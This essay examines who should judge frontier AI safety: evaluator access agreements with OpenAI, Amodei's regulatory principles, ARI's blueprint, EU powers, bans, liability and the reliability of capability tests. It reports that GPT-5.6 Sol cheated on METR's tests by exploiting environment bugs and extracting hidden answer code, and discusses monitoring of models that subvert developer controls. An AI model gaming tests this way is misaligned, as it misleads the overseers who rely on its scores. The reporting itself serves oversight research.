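
The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, asks developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The omissions she lists are real, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance and the standards she recommends would probably bring it business.

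In practice the developer picks the assessor and, since the accord is voluntary, presumably pays for the work. The assessor judges whether the developer's controls work, without a common standard for what counts as working. After a bad finding, the developer's own teams deal with the problem, and an independent committee of its board oversees the response. This could be effective if the committee is willing to delay a product. But Desai describes how a developer might avoid a bad finding by hiring an assessor for narrow work that leaves out the main risks. The favourable report would be accurate, but customers could easily mistake it for approval of the whole system.

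### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and OpenAI's terms

Some assessors have tried to supply the missing standard. On September 18, 2026, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several AI companies had already promised to let evaluators in. The letter's five conditions concern independence, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees. The signatories also called for stronger measures, like the Forum's AEF-1 standard, to standardise and enforce such conditions.

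Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give those two assessors' accounts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers all four. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, adds details of Apollo's access. The table compares the main terms with what the Forum asked for.

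| | The Forum's minimum | The terms with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The developer doesn't own or govern the assessor, has no other significant business with it, and doesn't make rewards depend on findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Scope | Several assessors covering a range of priority risks, including the developer's training, deployment and safeguard practices | Apollo: whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: monitoring and debugging training runs |
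| Duration | No minimum | Apollo Research: four months, with a team of six. Transluce: six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Models and data | The same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable work | UA.News: Apollo gets code, data and model versions for agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce: a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
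| Staff | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant employees | UA.News: Apollo may speak to employees selected by OpenAI and can suggest others. thezvi: Transluce gets access to researchers who can provide context |
| Redaction | Only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | thezvi: OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: OpenAI may ask for the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
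| Publication | The assessor has full editorial control and reports its methods, findings and terms | thezvi: Apollo will publish two reports, and Goodfire will publish as it goes. Transluce: one report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce may take concerns to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also gets its full report |

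The terms come closest to the Forum's conditions on openness about the assessment itself. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits of its work. If an assessor writes "we asked for these records and didn't get them", readers can tell an untested claim from one that passed.

Transluce writes that its access will not be comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to know whom it is letting into its offices, but the approval requirement also lets it turn away a critic without finding fault with the critic's work.

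Letting a company select the evidence also causes a statistical problem. If OpenAI has 40 alignment tests and shows an assessor 10 of its choosing, the assessor can judge those 10 but can't estimate how good the other 30 are. A random 10 would allow a rough estimate. Similarly, the employees a company selects may know less about its failures, or be less willing to discuss them, than those it leaves out.

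#### What readers won't see

Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch deception nine times out of ten in a released model but only five in an internal one. The public report could include the first figure but not the second, even though the internal model might be more capable and already in use on OpenAI's code. The Safety and Security Committee would see both figures. So for internal deployment, the public still has to rely on OpenAI's directors to act on the results.

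Apollo faces a different restriction. Under the terms thezvi quotes, it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The rule protects readers from rumors, but it may also keep them from learning of an employee's warning about a problem that left no records.

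OpenAI has also asked assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that this was among the seven principles for outside assessment that OpenAI issued in September. Security researchers commonly give software companies such time, because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. For a release decision, though, it matters whether the model stays unreleased until the period ends. If the developer can launch it before then, users will learn of the problem only after they have begun relying on the model.

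#### Four different kinds of work

The four assessments differ too much to treat as four opinions on the same question. Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, where outsiders apply their own methods. Transluce's pilot is mostly confirmatory. It could show that OpenAI's tests for deception are poor without showing how deceptive the models are.

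METR's work is closer to a robustness assessment. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Within that run and the agreed arrangements, METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if the two agree on its scope. According to Mother Jones, METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

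Goodfire's role is the least like a judge's. It studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Its help may make the models safer, but a company that works for a developer's engineers is poorly placed to judge whether those engineers succeeded.

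None of the four projects focuses mainly on whether AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, which are among the main triggers in developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI says the first phase covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and it has used other outside testers to check for dangerous abilities. This group therefore only partly meets the Forum's condition that several assessors cover a range of priority risks.

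The Forum also wants assessors to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that unflattering findings won't end their funding. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce a fee, but it controls the access Transluce would need for the deeper assessment it hopes to do in 2027. Because an assessor can depend on a company for access as well as money, evidence on whether auditors soften their findings for paying clients would not fully settle whether an assessor in Transluce's position would do the same.

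Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and Charles Foster of METR signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Their organisations later accepted less access than the minimum set out in the letter. The organisations may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none and could lead to more. But their acceptance also shows that the Forum's conditions have little force while a developer can ignore them and still find respected assessors.

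### The pledge of employee-like access

On September 12, Sam Altman matched a pledge by Anthropic to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. When OpenAI announced the terms, critics accused it of going back on that pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

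Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same accusation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he heard auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Nobody had a good answer, according to the account thezvi quotes. Fired employees may resent the company, but Transluce's own announcement supports their main claim about access.

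OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims.

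The reply is a fair defence of starting with a pilot. Slack may contain customers' information and personal matters, which even the Forum would let a company withhold. Every additional person with access to unreleased models also adds some security risk. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September than the company delivered in November. His pledge already contained a usable test, because OpenAI knows what its employees can see. The planned follow-up with Transluce would include more models and information about how test results affect release decisions, so it will give early evidence of whether access is deepening.

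thezvi identifies another omission, which more access to models wouldn't repair. None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Illinois audits will do roughly this from 2028, though without necessarily testing the models. Until then, OpenAI's pilots may show how well certain tests and monitors work without establishing whether the company kept its promises about them.

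OpenAI's assessors see more of the underlying evidence than the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports do, but they have less freedom to report it. Anthropic has pledged to go beyond these outside reviews by embedding evaluators. With the access it promised, an evaluator could check whether the evidence in a Risk Report is complete.

### Why assessors can't yet stop a release

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. At OpenAI, the outside assessors can take their findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has some power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for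 more information had in effect delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority, but the reasons for the delays are not public.

Transluce's findings could lead to a delay through the committee if its members agree that one is necessary. An assessor with its own veto would not have to persuade them. The veto would matter most when the evidence was strong and the product valuable, because directors might then hesitate to overrule management.

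But a veto would also make a private organisation responsible for decisions that affect millions of people. TechNet's objection to subjective judgements by auditors would be stronger if an auditor could keep a product off the market. An assessor could mistakenly keep a useful model from hospitals or approve a dangerous one, and the public would have no obvious way to remove that assessor. Developers would also have more reason to choose assessors they expected to approve their models. If the developer still picked the assessor and controlled its access, a veto could make an assessment look far more independent than it was.

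## Public permission, prohibition and release without permission

A public authority can hold a veto that would be hard to justify in private hands, because legislators can define its powers, courts can review its decisions, and voters can eventually replace the people who run it. Some people want the state to examine models and stop the dangerous ones, some want it to forbid certain kinds of AI altogether, and others would let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm.

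### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the state to examine models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory testing in June 2026. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. He argues that voluntary measures aren't enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, and he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

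The table lists Amodei's five principles, as summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What the law would require | What an inspector could check | What still needs defining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it, and public reports of serious incidents | Whether the company completed each assessment in time | How good an assessment has to be |
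| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a third party it licenses, with power for the authorities to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Whether a licensed tester ran the tests | Which results make a risk unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Whether evaluators can open the same systems as comparable staff | Which staff are comparable |
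| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future frontier models | The dates, and logs of the model's work between them | How much more capable a model must be, and what counts as exempt safety work |
| Pacing | Power to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Nothing yet | The thresholds, and how to measure a matching gain |

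It is easy to check that a company has done a risk assessment but hard to judge the assessment's quality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports requiring risk assessments but doesn't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game. He also worries that a legal duty to test models before release would change little unless a bad result had consequences, since the major developers already do such testing.

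Part of the testing principle could be made specific. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Amodei suggests that auditors stage cyberattacks to see how well a developer protects its model weights. A rule could set the attackers' budget and time limit, and fail the developer if the attackers extracted the weights. Auditors could not run a comparable exercise to test directly for loss of control over a model that doesn't yet exist.

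An evaluator may also see evidence that readers never do. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic withheld much of the underlying evidence from publication for commercial reasons, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Diario TI. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would therefore also need a rule on what they may publish.

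#### The waiting period

The speed limit is the easiest of the five to check. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people taking part. A company would have to wait 60 days before using "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, according to the essay quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anyone with dated records could tell whether a company had waited 60 days, without having to judge whether the model was safe.

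With a 60-day wait, each new model can help build the next at most about six times a year, and with a 90-day wait, about four times. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, which would allow 26. Training time could lower these numbers further, but the waits don't limit how much each model can improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating" (Common Dreams, 2026).

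The wording would also let a company avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Ten successive models, each 5% better than the last on some agreed scale, would together be 63% better, though none might count as "significantly" better than its predecessor. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait would prevent this. The exemption also needs a boundary, because code a model writes to monitor training runs more efficiently may also make the next model better. Inspectors would have to read logs of internal use as well as check dates.

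#### The test for blocking a model

The pacing principle is much less definite. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". An agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no values for them. He welcomes OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale of capability. But safety has no agreed unit, so nobody can calculate how much a company's monitoring must improve when its model's log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to 0.72.

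Technical laws commonly leave the numbers to an agency, and the numbers may need to change faster than Congress can act. But the statute would then have to require the agency to publish them before using them. Otherwise, a developer would be in no better position than Anthropic was when the government suspended access to Fable 5 without a published standard.

The wording also matters because Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted a much narrower power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that the only bill they had supported was an industry draft in October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay proposes letting the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, and leaving states largely free to pass stricter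 laws. A model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen might well pose an unacceptable risk even when no attack is imminent, so the October draft could let it stay on the market.

Anthropic's latest voluntary measure is also only partly checkable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Outsiders can in principle verify when pretraining starts, but only Anthropic knows what progress would satisfy it.

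### Government examiners under ARI's blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, has worked out the procedure in more detail. It says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or rival proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Under its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would apply to internal deployment as well as public release.

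ARI would have government examiners check whether a developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private assessors could eventually help check compliance, but they would never judge whether a framework is good enough, because that judgement helps determine what the public standard should be. Only the government could impose binding consequences, however capable the private assessors became.

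This division would take effect in stages. At first, the government would do all the examinations, since ARI sees no healthy market of private assessors today. Once a field such as cybersecurity had enough accredited assessors, each developer would be examined by both the government and an assessor of its choice. Later, two private assessors could examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government would still do some examinations so that its staff kept their skills. A large difference between two assessments would prompt a review, so the regulator could notice a lenient assessor without repeating all of that assessor's work.

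ARI also proposes that when the evidence is inconclusive and the parties dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should halt until they resolve the dispute. For dangers that the standards didn't anticipate, senior officials could order an immediate halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

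Doubt thus counts against the developer under a published standard and against the government in an emergency. This division is sensible because a developer can prepare for a published standard but not for an unforeseen order. The rule for published standards needs a limit, though, because an official who wanted to stop a model could dispute one safeguard after another. The law should therefore specify who may raise a dispute and how long it can last.

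The amendment rule would stop the regulator from reducing the public's safety margin. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if better methods made it unnecessary, but people could check that the margin hadn't shrunk only if the regulator had measured it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI specifies who judges compliance much more fully than Amodei does, but it leaves the regulator to set most of the pass marks.

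### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a public judge with power over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them, mainly as follows:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If these don't settle whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
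3. It can open a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or ignoring a required measure.

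A developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and tell the Commission when a model crosses the Act's computing threshold, but it can then put the model on the market without the Commission's approval. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

The standard for intervening is fairly open-ended. Article 93 lets the Commission require risk reduction when its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's procedure is therefore much clearer than the standard a model must meet. That may be tolerable for a power that officials use rarely and courts can review, but it gives developers little help in predicting whether a particular model will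 stay on sale.

Few other governments may be ready to do even this much. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries. They found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. A law that lets a public authority judge compliance won't accomplish much if the authority has nobody who can test the model.

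### Prohibition until conditions are met

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to stay in place at least until there is strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably.

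The statement doesn't name anyone to certify that its conditions are met. Suppose a survey found that 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be controllable. Some people would call that a consensus, while others would object that a fifth of the experts expected to lose control. The result would also depend on who was surveyed, since many of the people who know most about the technology work for companies that want to build it. Public support is no easier to define, since it could mean an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. One country's public would also be approving a risk to all the others.

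Supporters of prohibition can reply that those who want to build advanced AI should have to specify the conditions. The company that wants to sell a new medicine, not the patients, has to propose a trial that could show it works. As long as prohibition is the default, vague conditions hurt the builders most, so they have good reason to suggest precise ones.

This is a strong reply, but it settles only who should draft the test. If the builders could also approve their own draft, they would again be judging themselves, so some public body would have to approve both the test and the result. Governments can't hand the builders the job of defining what the ban covers in the same way, because people who may go to prison for building a forbidden system need to know which systems are forbidden.

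#### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. Individuals who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. Sanders said that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill.

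The sponsors have described the ban's scope in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that equalled people at a third of all mental tasks might be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the press release's. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", so a prosecutor might argue that the summary's wording covers models now on sale.

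To check either version, someone would have to list the tasks, choose the people to compare against and set a threshold score. The ban also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test for this ability by letting a system try, so a judge would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It is easier to check whether a department has opened and issued rules than whether scientists have reached a consensus. But the department could open and issue rules without anyone having learned how to control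 advanced AI. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so Congress would have to repeal it, and no official would have to certify that it was time to lift it.

The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift, but Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence.

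Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, values the technology's benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country, since the fear of rivals is an argument only against stopping alone. The bill partly addresses this fear by making it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Neither measure guarantees that other governments would comply.

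Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that deciding case by case which models to permit will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Companies might then continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. If they are right, one advantage of a ban is that no official has to declare a particular superintelligence safe. But officials would still need tests to recognise a system approaching the banned level, and a misleading result could let a company exceed that level unnoticed.

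### Release first and liability afterwards

The alternative is to let developers release models without permission and have courts make them pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell set out much of the economics in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it saves the expense of supervising companies that never cause harm. It works badly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

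AI developers have a large knowledge advantage over an agency, which has to learn from them what a model can do. Officials can also wrongly approve a model or wrongly block one, and they are more likely to be blamed for a wrong approval. Legislators will demand an explanation if an official approves a model that later helps an attacker, but if the official blocks a model that would have helped find a new drug, the patients who would have benefited will probably never know. An official may also want to please a minister, help a favoured company or protect a future career in the industry.

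Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a version of this argument against Amodei's essay. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, he complains that the essay spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei and ARI would both exempt small developers. That would help newcomers at first, but they would have to comply as soon as they began to catch up.

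These are good reasons to limit what officials can do, but they don't make compensation possible for every harm. Suppose a company with assets A could cause a harm of size H, and could spend money to lower the probability of that harm by Δp. Society gains from the spending up to

Δp × H,

but a company that cares only about its own losses will spend no more than

Δp × min(H, A),

because it can't pay out more than it has. If H is $2 trillion, A is $100 billion and the precaution would lower the probability by one percentage point, the precaution is worth up to $20 billion to society and only $1 billion to the company. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers also have limited funds. And no payment compensates people who have died. In the worst case that supporters of prohibition fear, there would be no victims left to sue and no court to hear them.

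Liability can fail for smaller disasters too. After a biological attack, the victims would have to show that a particular model had helped and that its developer had been careless, which could be hard if the attacker had used several models or a stolen copy. Liability also still requires a standard. A court would have to decide years later whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", a term at least as vague as "adequate safeguards".

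Amodei and ARI would both keep liability alongside regulation, and neither would let a developer escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the rules. Unlike supporters of liability alone, they think someone should be able to stop a model before it does harm. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest deciding this by the kind of harm. They give priority to rapid response for frequent harms that spread quickly. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance. By that reasoning, the courts can deal with a faulty coding assistant that deletes a customer's files, but a model that could help start a pandemic needs to be tested before it is deployed.

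An official who wrongly blocks a model can usually allow its release later, but nobody can recall a pathogen that a released model helped someone create. This favours requiring permission before release where the risks are gravest. The argument has limits, because delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment that the model would have found.

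## Can present tests support a pass mark?

Requiring permission before release protects people only if somebody can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A fixed pass mark relies on a test to do this, and the test has to meet four requirements. It has to measure the harm people fear, or something that closely tracks it. Competent testers working separately have to get results on the same side of the mark. The test has to keep distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones as they all improve. And a developer must not be able to change a model's score by training for the test without changing the underlying ability or behaviour.

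A test that misses one of these requirements can still be useful in a safety case, because whoever judges the case can give a doubtful score less weight. But a pass mark of 50 fails a system that scores 49 and passes one that scores 51, however unreliable the scores are.

### One model, several scores

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

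P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

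| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the test's reliable range |

If a condition had required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under two of the three methods, but not under METR's usual one. The usual method's interval, 5 to 40 hours, allows for chance in the results but not for the choice of method, so a reader who saw only that row would think the model was clearly below 50 hours.

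A condition could specify in advance how to score cheating, which would make testers' results more consistent but not necessarily correct. If the concern is an agent that breaks out of its limits, skill at exploiting a test environment is part of the danger, and counting it as failure lowers the model's score for showing that skill. If the concern is a model that can replace researchers, cheating is not evidence of research ability. Testers also have to detect cheating before they can score it. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and people to review them, and it believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same scoring rule and still get different results.

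METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That judgement was reasonable, but METR could not have reached it by applying a pass mark to its own test.

ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of losing them. In the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the second set-up, its score never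 fell below 96.7%.

The two scores serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. But people easily mix them up. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two figures came from different set-ups. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that changing the set-up to keep the reasoning and condense the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

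OpenAI wanted the higher score, since a high score on these games doesn't trigger any safeguards. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards would prefer the lower score, and could defend the plain set-up as neutral. A capability threshold should therefore specify the strongest set-up that a real user or thief could assemble.

### Models that outgrow their tests

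In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model solved three of five such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". That would show that it had crossed a 10-hour threshold, but not whether it had crossed a 40-hour one. Results also become less stable as models approach the longest horizon the tests can measure. METR (2026) found in March that its figures were increasingly sensitive to choices in the analysis, and correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take a model from 11 hours to about 9, below a 10-hour threshold it had seemed to cross.

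METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

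On METR's original chart, horizons doubled about every four months. At that rate, raising a test's ceiling tenfold, to 160 hours, would add about 13 months (4 × log₂(10)) before models reached it. Timing one person on one 160-hour task would take four weeks of full-time work.

Open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement, but people have to grade them. In one METR task, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Other graders might have been more lenient. Using open-ended tasks to extend a test's range could therefore make it harder for separate testers to agree.

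### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was, until this year, a standard test of programming ability. It has 500 real software problems, and a model passes one if its solution passes a set of hidden checks. OpenAI, which had helped create the test, had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. For example, some checks required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and so rejected correct solutions.

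That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the test. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84%. A capability threshold set at 90% might never have been reached, however good the models became.

A model could still pass some faulty problems by remembering the answers, because the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the test. Each could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI also found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them.

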